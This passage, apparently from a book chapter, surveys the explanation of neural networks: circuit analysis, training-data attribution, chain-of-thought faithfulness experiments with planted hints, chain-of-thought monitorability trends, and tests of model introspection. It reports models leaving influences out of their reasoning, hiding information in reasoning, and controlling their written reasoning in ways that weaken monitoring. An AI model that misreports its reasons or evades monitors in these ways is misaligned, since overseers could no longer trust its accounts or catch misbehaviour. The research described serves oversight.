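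Patching is one of the main tools for finding *circuits*, which are small parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. Researchers have looked for circuits behind tasks such as adding two numbers. Another standard task is completing a text that mentions two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". Researchers found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and proposed a simple algorithm that it seemed to carry out. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on prompts that broke the algorithm's assumptions. They concluded that circuits may be more flexible and general than previously thought. Their result supports the circuit but suggests that the algorithm doesn't fully describe how it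 works.

The result also depends on the size of the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined circuits made of large components and circuits made of individual units. The large components recurred across examples of a task, and disabling them hurt the model's performance more than disabling a random set of the same size. But much the same components turned up in unrelated tasks, so knowing that they matter explains little about how the model does any particular task. The circuits of individual units differed between tasks, but they also differed between examples of the same task.

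### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even the detector network can be described in more than one way. The unit *h*₁ is 1 when income is not high and 0 when it is, so it detects low incomes. If we swap the meanings of 0 and 1, it represents high incomes equally well, and we can describe the network as approving if income is high *and* the record is clean. Méloux and colleagues treat this sort of relabelling as trivial and exclude it from the tens of thousands of accounts they counted for one tiny XOR network.

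Those accounts came from finding a sub-network and then interpreting it. Méloux and colleagues also tried the reverse, proposing an algorithm and then looking for its steps in the network. They tested two algorithms on the same XOR network and found 159 ways to match their steps to groups of units, with perfect matches for both. Each match passed the usual test, in which researchers change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree.

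The problem was worse in larger networks. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

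*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about matching algorithms to networks. A match requires an *alignment map*, which translates a network's activations into the values that the algorithm uses. If there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm matches any network that gives the same answers. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm's steps itself, and produce new activations that lead to the required output. The match can therefore succeed even if the network doesn't use the algorithm.

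Their experiments show that ordinary training can find such maps. They used the task with two names and an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. A flexible map matched the algorithm even to language models that were too small to have learned the task, and it reached perfect agreement with models whose weights were random. But training does not always find the maps that the theorem guarantees. On a different task, agreement for one of the algorithms stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough.

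Barzilay and colleagues built the link between reasoning and explanation into their expert system. With a neural network, researchers have to look for that link afterwards, and Sutter and colleagues show that an unrestricted search will nearly always find one.

### How to narrow the choice

One remedy is to restrict the maps, and many researchers allow only linear ones, in which each value the algorithm uses corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, agreement under linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible maps fitted just as well before the model had learned anything. This makes the linear result look more like a fact about the model. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. A linear map also sometimes did better at the task than the model.

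Allowing only linear maps could also rule out the correct explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way. It also reports that researchers had not yet found a large pretrained language model that does this with a value shown to affect its behaviour. A report based on linear maps should therefore state that it assumes the network stores information linearly.

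Another remedy is to test the map on cases it has not seen. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, agreement was low. It should have been high if the map had captured how the model handles names in general. A stricter test would use the proposed explanation to predict the results of new interventions, such as patching combinations of units that nobody has patched before. This would rule out at least one of any two explanations that predict different results, but it couldn't distinguish explanations that predict the same result for every intervention.

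Some disagreements may matter less than they seem to. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits extracted from different kinds of input had different structures but carried out the same computation. In that case, a claim about which units are in "the" circuit would be unsupported, but a claim about what the circuit computes could still hold. However, Méloux and colleagues' XOR accounts often disagree about the computation too. These researchers also doubt that preferring the simplest account would settle the matter, since one extra unit is a poor reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

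Developers can instead change the network so that there is less to dispute, as Clancey did with NEOMYCIN. In a *weight-sparse* network, training forces most of the weights to zero, leaving few connections to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) had a language model describe what individual weights do and scored the descriptions on new text. In the sparse models, 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores reflected consistent differences between weights. In an ordinary pretrained model, barely half of the variation did, and almost none of the weights still counted as interpretable when the test was repeated on other text.

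An explanation system can also report an experiment without labeling the units. For example, it can report that setting a particular unit to 0 turns the refusal into an approval. This is true of the detector network whether the unit stands for a low income or for the absence of a high one. That may be enough for an engineer, but an applicant would learn very little from it.

### Why does the network have these weights?

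Neither weights nor activations show where the weights came from. A programmer could have typed in the weights of the lender's detector network, and a training program could have arrived at the same numbers from the 100 records or from a thousand similar ones. To explain why the network checks for past defaults at all, someone needs to know about the training data.

The lender's records contain ten people with a high income and a past default, all of whom were refused. In the other 90 records, everyone with a high income was approved and everyone else was refused, so a network could fit those 90 perfectly using income alone. To fit the ten as well, it has to use past defaults. Removing any one of the ten wouldn't change this, because the network still couldn't fit the other nine using income alone. A method that measures the influence of one record at a time could therefore find that each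 of the ten has almost no influence.

Barez and colleagues survey several approaches to *training-data attribution*, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. They need different information:

- **Text matching** looks for passages in a model's output that also occur word for word in the training text. It needs a searchable copy of that text. A match shows that the model was trained on the passage, but not that the passage caused the output.
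- **Retraining** measures how the output changes when the model learns from different subsets of the data. This is the most direct test, and could reveal the combined effect of the ten records if some subsets left out all of them. It is also far too expensive to do many times with a large model.
- **Gradient methods** estimate what retraining would show. Some calculate how the final weights would shift if one example counted for slightly more. Others use copies of the model saved during training, and add up how much learning from the example would have helped or hurt the answer in question at each stage.

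Gradient methods need the training examples as well as the weights, and those that track how the network changed also need copies of the weights saved during training. If a company has deleted the examples or copies, or never kept them, no one can recover them from the final weights.

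## Do language models describe correctly how they reached an answer?

A language model will nearly always give a fluent reply when asked why it gave an answer. Suppose a model has approved one of the lender's applicants and the loan officer types "Why?" The model can use the text of the conversation to write its reply, including the lender's policy and its own answer. It can also use many of the activations that led to the answer, because each layer of a transformer can read what lower layers computed at earlier positions in the text. It can't use what the last layer computed, except through the token that layer produced. The model's weights also reflect whatever it learned in training about how people usually explain such answers.

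Of these, only the activations could show how the model reached this particular answer, and nothing in ordinary training makes the reply depend on them. Training first adjusts the weights so that the network predicts text people wrote, and later so that its replies score well with human raters or automatic graders. Neither stage checks explanations against the activations. "Income is high and there is no past default" would be a natural reply to the officer even if the model had based its answer on the applicant's postcode.

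A language model has no counterpart to MYCIN's history tree, so researchers have to check its explanations against other evidence.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where researchers could compare a model's explanation with part of its computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the standard school method: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens to get 9.

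The researchers then used circuit methods to trace the answer back through the network and found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at about 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other used only the last digits to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

| Part of the sum | The model's explanation | What the tracing found |
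|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5 |
| Carrying | Carry the 1 | No such step |
| Tens | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | The total is near 92 |

The explanation is a sound justification, since carrying does give 95, but it is mostly false as a process explanation. The part about the last digit is nearly accurate. The network seems to have memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do.

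There is also evidence that the last-digit component affects the output and isn't merely active at the same time. The same component was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation. The model could find the year by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is the expected change if the component supplies the last digit, since 9 + 9 = 18.

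It is harder to rule out that the model also carried the 1. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The model could have carried the 1 in the part the method missed, although the two known routes would be enough to reach the answer without carrying.

The tracing also started from the token "95" and worked backwards, so it explains the answer but not the sentence about carrying. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. The model would then be much like Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator, which learns to sound convincing. Anthropic's guess is reasonable, but the tracing did not test it.

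In a second case, the researchers traced the working that the model wrote before its answer. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the model can't compute that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the tracing showed that it had reached 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the working changed to reach the new one. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

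### Planting a hint

According to Anthropic, understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. Researchers can test far more answers by changing the input instead. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint toward one option. If the model switches to that option when given the hint, the hint affected its answer, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint omits a cause. The test works like Le Merrer and Trédan's incoherent pairs and needs no access to the weights.

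Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biases to prompts, for example by arranging the answers to worked examples in a positional pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The biases shifted the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations did not mention these biases.

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models*, which write out long working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by adding six types of hint to questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.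 Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length does not indicate completeness.

Chen and colleagues also studied models that had come to use hints more through reinforcement learning. These models mentioned the hints in less than 2 per cent of cases. This is unsurprising if the training rewarded only the final answer, because describing how the model reached it would not have increased the reward.

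Young ran the same six types of hint on 12 *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered each of 498 questions once without a hint and six times with one, making 41,832 runs in all. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. Models acknowledged 53.9 per cent of hints that played on their tendency to agree with the user, but only 35.5 per cent of hints that appealed to consistency.

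These rates are inexact because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. Young's higher figures are therefore not enough to conclude that reasoning models have become more open since Chen and colleagues' study. A model that is almost evenly split between two options may also switch after almost any change in the wording, and it is unclear what a good explanation of that switch would contain.

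The rates also depend on which influence the researchers introduce. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. The model may mention harmful hints more often because they conflict with the rest of its working, while helpful ones fit in and need no comment. If so, a high rate on misleading hints would be weak evidence of how often models acknowledge the influences that matter in everyday use.

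Young also searched for keywords acknowledging the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress mention of it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

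### Mentioning a hint and admitting to using it

A model can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason, so Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, counted only reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer. They asked 15 open-weight models for help with two-sided questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and planted information about which side the user would prefer. This was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. The information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had looked it up.

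If *F* is the share of answers that follow the preference and *V* is the share of those in which the reasoning states the decision to follow it, then the share of all answers that follow it without saying so is

*F* · (1 − *V*)

With *F* at 0.5 and *V* at 0.4, that would be 30 per cent.

For all 15 models, *V* was lower when the model had to infer the preference, and also when the material came through a tool. Moving the material from the user's message to a tool lowered *V* by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and by 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues checked 11 of the models, and each identified the user's side correctly more than 80 per cent of the time when that was its only task, so misreading did not cause the lower *V* in those models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between message and tool by at most 7 points.

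In some of the silent cases, the answer may have matched the user's preference by chance. Gema and colleagues counted only questions on which the same model had taken no firm position without the planted material, but each question had only two sides, and overall, answers matched the preference between 43 and 58 per cent of the time. If material from tools influences answers less, more of the matches in that condition would be accidental, and the model would have no decision to report. That could account for part of the gap.

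The influence can even be in the model's own reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a passage into a model's written reasoning. The passage told the model to leave out something the answer would normally include and gave a reason, such as avoiding Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted the name. The passage shaped the outputs, but the models did not disclose its influence. Lack of access can't explain the failure to disclose, because the passage was in the text that the model was continuing.

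There is also evidence that a network's activations contain information about hints that its text leaves out. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), as summarised in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), used *probes*, small classifiers that read activations. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint. They did as well as a second language model that read all the reasoning afterwards, and probes that read the activations after the reasoning was complete did better. Someone using probes could therefore find out about the hint, whether or not the model could report it.

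### Do people do any better?

In a study Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference.

The stocking experiment closely resembles Turpin and colleagues' work on positional patterns. In both cases, the researchers knew about the influence because they had compared many choices. A shopper saw one row of stockings and made one choice, just as a model in a hint experiment sees only one version of the question. Neither has other answers of its own to compare, so each would have to detect the influence some other way.

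Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only heard a situation described tended to name the same causes as the people who had been in it. They concluded that both groups relied on shared theories about why people do things. Anthropic explains the addition case similarly, with the model relying on a theory learned from text that people wrote.

A theory of how people reason is more likely to be wrong about a language model than about a person, particularly for skills that the network acquired without instructions. Someone who says they carried the 1 is probably right, even if they are relying on a general belief about how adults add, because they learned to add that way at school. Claude gave the same explanation based on descriptions of human arithmetic, but nobody had taught it to add that way.

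The comparison with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers is also weaker for a reasoning model. The shoppers explained their choice after making it, whereas a reasoning model writes its working before it answers, and the working can affect the answer.

### Is written reasoning a log?

MYCIN added an entry to its history tree when a rule ran. A reasoning model generates a line such as "The applicant's income is high" in its working because those words are a likely continuation of the text. No mechanism adds a line each time the network completes a step.

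A language model's written reasoning can be part of the computation that produces its answer, even if it describes that computation poorly. Everything the model writes becomes part of the input for every later token, so deleting the reasoning may change the answer. By contrast, deleting the finished entries from MYCIN's history tree would have spoiled its explanations without changing its diagnosis.

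Lanham and colleagues (2023) measured how much Claude models' answers depend on their written reasoning. As Young describes, they cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it, or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answers changed. A model didn't need the second half of its reasoning if its answer stays the same when that half is deleted. If a planted mistake carries through to the answer, the model was using the text. The results varied substantially between tasks, so no single figure describes how far a model relies on what it writes.

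A model's answer may depend on its written reasoning but not on what that reasoning appears to mean. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can hide information in their reasoning in a form that people cannot interpret. Paraphrasing the reasoning is a useful check for this, because it preserves the meaning for a reader but is likely to disrupt a code that depends on the exact words.

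For some problems, developers can make the written steps produce the answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates the question into a program, such as one in Python, and an ordinary interpreter runs it. For the lender, the model might write "approve if income_high and not past_default", and the interpreter would apply that line to the applicant. The answer then follows from the written rule, just as MYCIN's conclusions followed from its rules. The method does not explain why the model wrote that rule, and it doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can turn into symbols.

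### When the model has to write

A standard transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a long calculation whose steps each depend on the previous one may not fit into a single pass. The model can write down an intermediate result and continue from it in the next pass. If a model fails a problem when it has to answer immediately but solves it when it can write out steps first, the written steps were probably part of the computation.

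A model that solves a problem internally and then writes out a textbook solution may produce exactly the same text as a model that needed to write every line, so a reader may not be able to tell from the text alone which happened. Showing that the model cannot solve the problem without writing rules out the first case, at least for the part of the problem that is too long for a single pass.

Researchers have applied this idea to hints by making them hard to decode. A hint might state that the number of the right option is the remainder when 17 × 23 + 6 is divided by 4. The total is 397, so the remainder is 1. A model that needs to write out this arithmetic will leave evidence in its reasoning if it follows the hint.

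*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) extended an earlier experiment of this kind to eleven models and added four more ways to encode a hint. Whether a model had to write out its reasoning to use a hint depended on the model as well as the hint. For example, most could solve the deductive puzzles without writing, but gpt-oss-120b relied heavily on written reasoning. Models seldom followed a hint without mentioning it, even when they could have worked it out silently.

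The second result is encouraging, but necessity can't explain it, and nobody had told these models to conceal anything. The researchers conjecture that later stages of training may have entrenched a habit of writing things out. If so, different training could remove the habit.

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, what it writes may not be a full explanation. It may have to write down a calculation but not why it is doing it, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a monitor can fail in these conditions too.

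A monitor can work with an incomplete account of a model's reasoning, as long as the text often contains a sign when something is wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended that developers read models' reasoning for signs of an intention to misbehave, but warned that the method was imperfect and perhaps fragile. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguished reasoning that mirrors the computation from reasoning that is only informative about it. An applicant who asks why a model refused a loan needs a more reliable account, because a text that is informative on average may still give the wrong reason for that refusal.

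### Solving hard problems without writing

Models need to write out their reasoning for fewer problems than before. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reported in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

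One of AISI's tests had models solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the models AISI had tested earlier managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

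So when GPT-6 Astra writes out a solution to a 20-minute problem, a correct answer is no longer good evidence that it used the written steps. It would have been better evidence with an earlier model. The result does not show that GPT-6 Astra solves such problems without relying on written steps when it is free to write them. It may well use them, but showing this would take a separate test, perhaps Lanham and colleagues' method of planting mistakes in the steps.

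OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, traces the change to how developers build models. A major influence is *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their steps, and lowering perplexity is a central aim of the first stage of training. Making better models would therefore tend to produce more silent reasoning, even if developers aren't trying to hide anything.

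Some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence on perplexity and cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, a network that runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. That would let it fit a longer calculation into each token, and the argument from necessity depends on how long that calculation can be.

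Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described their lack of control as reassuring, since it makes it hard for a model to remove incriminating content from its reasoning. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase control. AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still had difficulty doing it over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

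Wang and colleagues measure how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. They consider these abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can work, but expect growth in both to make models harder to monitor as they become more capable. A first check on whether a model's written steps reflect its reasoning is to ask the same question again without letting it write any steps. If the model now fails, the steps probably helped it reach the answer. If it still succeeds, we would need other evidence that the steps reflect its reasoning.

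## Does a language model have access to its own states that an outsider lacks?

If a language model answers a hard question without writing any steps, the steps are recorded only in its activations. The network that computed them also writes the explanation, so it could report facts about its own processing that nobody could learn by reading its text. Philosophers call this advantage *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or from what you tell them.

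### Who counts as an outsider?

Only you can feel your hunger, but anyone with a copy of a language model's weights can run it on the same text and read every activation. A definition of privileged access for machines must therefore specify what the outsider may use.

Aoki and colleagues let the outsider see only the model's input and output text. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) also gives the outsider the model's training data. Under its definition, a model has introspective access to a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, even when given the first model's training data, does not. "I am GPT-4o" would probably fail this test, because developers tend to put such facts in a model's training data or instructions. "I am bad at multiplying three-digit numbers" could pass, but not if the training data included many corrections of the model's sums, since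 another model could draw the same conclusion from them.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a harder test, which requires a model's method of learning about its own states to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They imagine someone taking a sleeping patient's temperature and showing the patient the thermometer afterwards. The patient can correctly report a fever, and the fever did cause the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer just as well. If a model's self-reports are like this, a developer gains nothing by asking the model instead of an outside evaluator.

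Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that introspection requires privileged access but don't consider it sufficient, because everything a language model does depends on its activations. A model that labels a film review as positive is using its activations, but nobody would call that introspection. They also require *second-order computation*, meaning that the report must come from a state that represents something about another of the model's states, such as "my answer was a guess".

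A report can be reliable without meeting that condition. Suppose tampering with a network makes its activations larger, and a simple rule prints "My activations were altered" whenever their size passes a threshold. The rule might detect tampering very well, but it would only be responding to a quantity, as a thermostat does, and not introspecting. Singh and colleagues admit they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

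### Guessing the temperature

A language model's *temperature* setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini wrote a short sentence about elephants and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. With one style of prompt, it was right at both settings. The paper counts this as a "lightweight" form of introspection, since the temperature affected the report through the sentence.

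Song and colleagues suspected that a model reporting its own temperature was only judging the style of the sentence it had written. They asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families to write factual, crazy or neutral sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the real setting, every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence. When other models were shown the same prompts and sentences, they judged the temperature as well as the model that had written the sentence, and neither did better than chance.

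This result is strong evidence against one claim of introspection, but temperature is unusually hard for a model to report. The surrounding software applies it after the network has calculated the probabilities for the next token, so only its effects on the text reach the network. We can't infer much from this result about states that the activations do contain.

### Can a model predict its own answers?

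Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own next answer, which the network does compute. They gave the model a question and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The model had to reply immediately, without first writing out the answer. They then asked the original question separately to check the prediction.

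At first, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then *fine-tuned* each model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples, using 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on datasets that they had left out of the fine-tuning:

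| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o is the more capable model, so general ability can't explain why Llama predicted itself better. Giving GPT-4o more examples didn't close the gap, because its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000.

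Two further results are hard to explain by memorised facts. First, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it to predict its new behaviour. Where its answers had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. Second, the self-trained models gave fairly accurate probabilities for their own behaviour. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70 per cent of the time. The models' predictions were much closer to the correct probabilities after self-training than after training on another model, although the training had shown them only their most likely answers.

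The researchers propose *self-simulation* as the mechanism. When asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", the model might first compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and then pick out the "u" in later ones. This would explain why the models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write, because a single pass through the network is too short to simulate a long text. Singh and colleagues point out that self-simulation needs no second-order computation, since the model computes an ordinary answer and reads a property from it.

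Self-simulation could still produce a true input-output explanation. If the loan officer asks whether the model would have approved the applicant with a past default, the model could simulate the changed application and report the result. But the officer could submit the changed application to the model and get a more reliable answer with about the same amount of computation. If outsiders may query the model, self-prediction therefore seems to fail Song and colleagues' test, which takes the amount of computation into account, although they cite Binder and colleagues' study as evidence of privileged access. Binder and colleagues concede that, for much the same reason, their tasks have no practical use.

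The self-prediction advantage also disappeared on a task similar to the experiments with planted hints. When the task was to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o was right 76.5 per cent of the time.

### Reporting how much each factor counts

Explanations often say how heavily different factors weighed in a decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report such weights by giving them preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 agents, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a flat. Each pair of options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each agent had a random weight between −100 and +100 for every attribute. The agent chose whichever option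 had the higher total

Σ ωᵢ · *o*ᵢ

where ωᵢ is the weight on attribute *i* and *o*ᵢ is the option's score on it, adjusted to a common scale.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, without showing them the weights. They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a decision as each agent and report how heavily they weighed each attribute. These conversations contained no earlier choices from which the models could infer the answer.

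| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on correct reports for other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |

These figures are correlations, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relation. At a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and at 0.74 they account for about 55 per cent. The trained models come close to the best result Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people, about 0.80. Any single reported weight could still be badly wrong.

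Training on correct reports also helped with preferences the models already had. For 100 agents who had not appeared in any fine-tuning, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is more useful than the one for instilled preferences, because outside experiments people would want to ask about the preferences a model already has. But it is less well controlled, because these agents' weights were not random, and a model could have guessed some of them from what people have written about characters such as Jean Valjean.

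Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether any of this is introspection. Learning to make Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly without examining the decision process. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but note that the models have privileged access only compared with an outsider limited to one conversation. Someone who can collect a model's choices can estimate the weights behind them, which is how the researchers checked the reports.

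### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a pattern representing a known concept directly to a model's activations, instead of training the model, and then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The text of the conversation contains no clue to the injection, so a correct report meets the condition of privileged access by design.

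*Introspection or entropy?*, a re-examination of the test in open models, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed that a concept had been injected and named it in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. False alarms are rare, and Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found none across varied prompts, with moderate detection rates. Detection was best when the model was in its usual assistant role, which suggests that the later stages of training bring out the ability.

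With these rates, a "yes" is much more informative than a "no". Suppose a model detects 20 per cent of injections, never raises a false alarm, and faces 50 trials with an injection and 50 without. It answers "yes" 10 times and is right every time. It answers "no" 90 times and is right 50 times, or 56 per cent, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Singh and colleagues questioned what a model's "yes" means in Lindsey's experiment. Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" were true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This makes the model's state unusual without anyone directly altering its activations.

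The researchers could not test Lindsey's versions of Claude, so they used open-weight models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B showed the pattern found in Claude, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also often reported an injection when the researchers had only manipulated the prompt. That might be reasonable when the only other answer is "nothing happened", so the researchers ran another version of the test that added "manipulation of the text" as an option. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result, also failed this version.

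At most, these models' reports show that they can tell something is unusual. They don't show that the models know someone changed their activations, because the models give the same report when nobody has. The result doesn't prove that the models lack introspection, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, and Claude might do better.

Singh and colleagues describe work by Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the injected concept, and often guess a common word instead. Macar and colleagues, however, report that a single linear confound does not fully explain detection. This is evidence against the simplest explanations other than introspection, such as a rule that responds to one measurable quantity.

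Training can greatly improve a model's detection of injected thoughts. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a fine-tuned DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights correctly reported an injected thought about a volcano, a concept absent from its fine-tuning. In later work by Rivera and Africa, which Singh and colleagues summarise, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion weights detected 95.5 per cent of injections with no false positives. Fine-tuning may have installed a special mechanism for the task, so the result doesn't show what the original model could do. But a developer who wanted to detect tampering would care more about whether the fine-tuned model could detect kinds of tampering absent from its training.

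### Labels taken from activations

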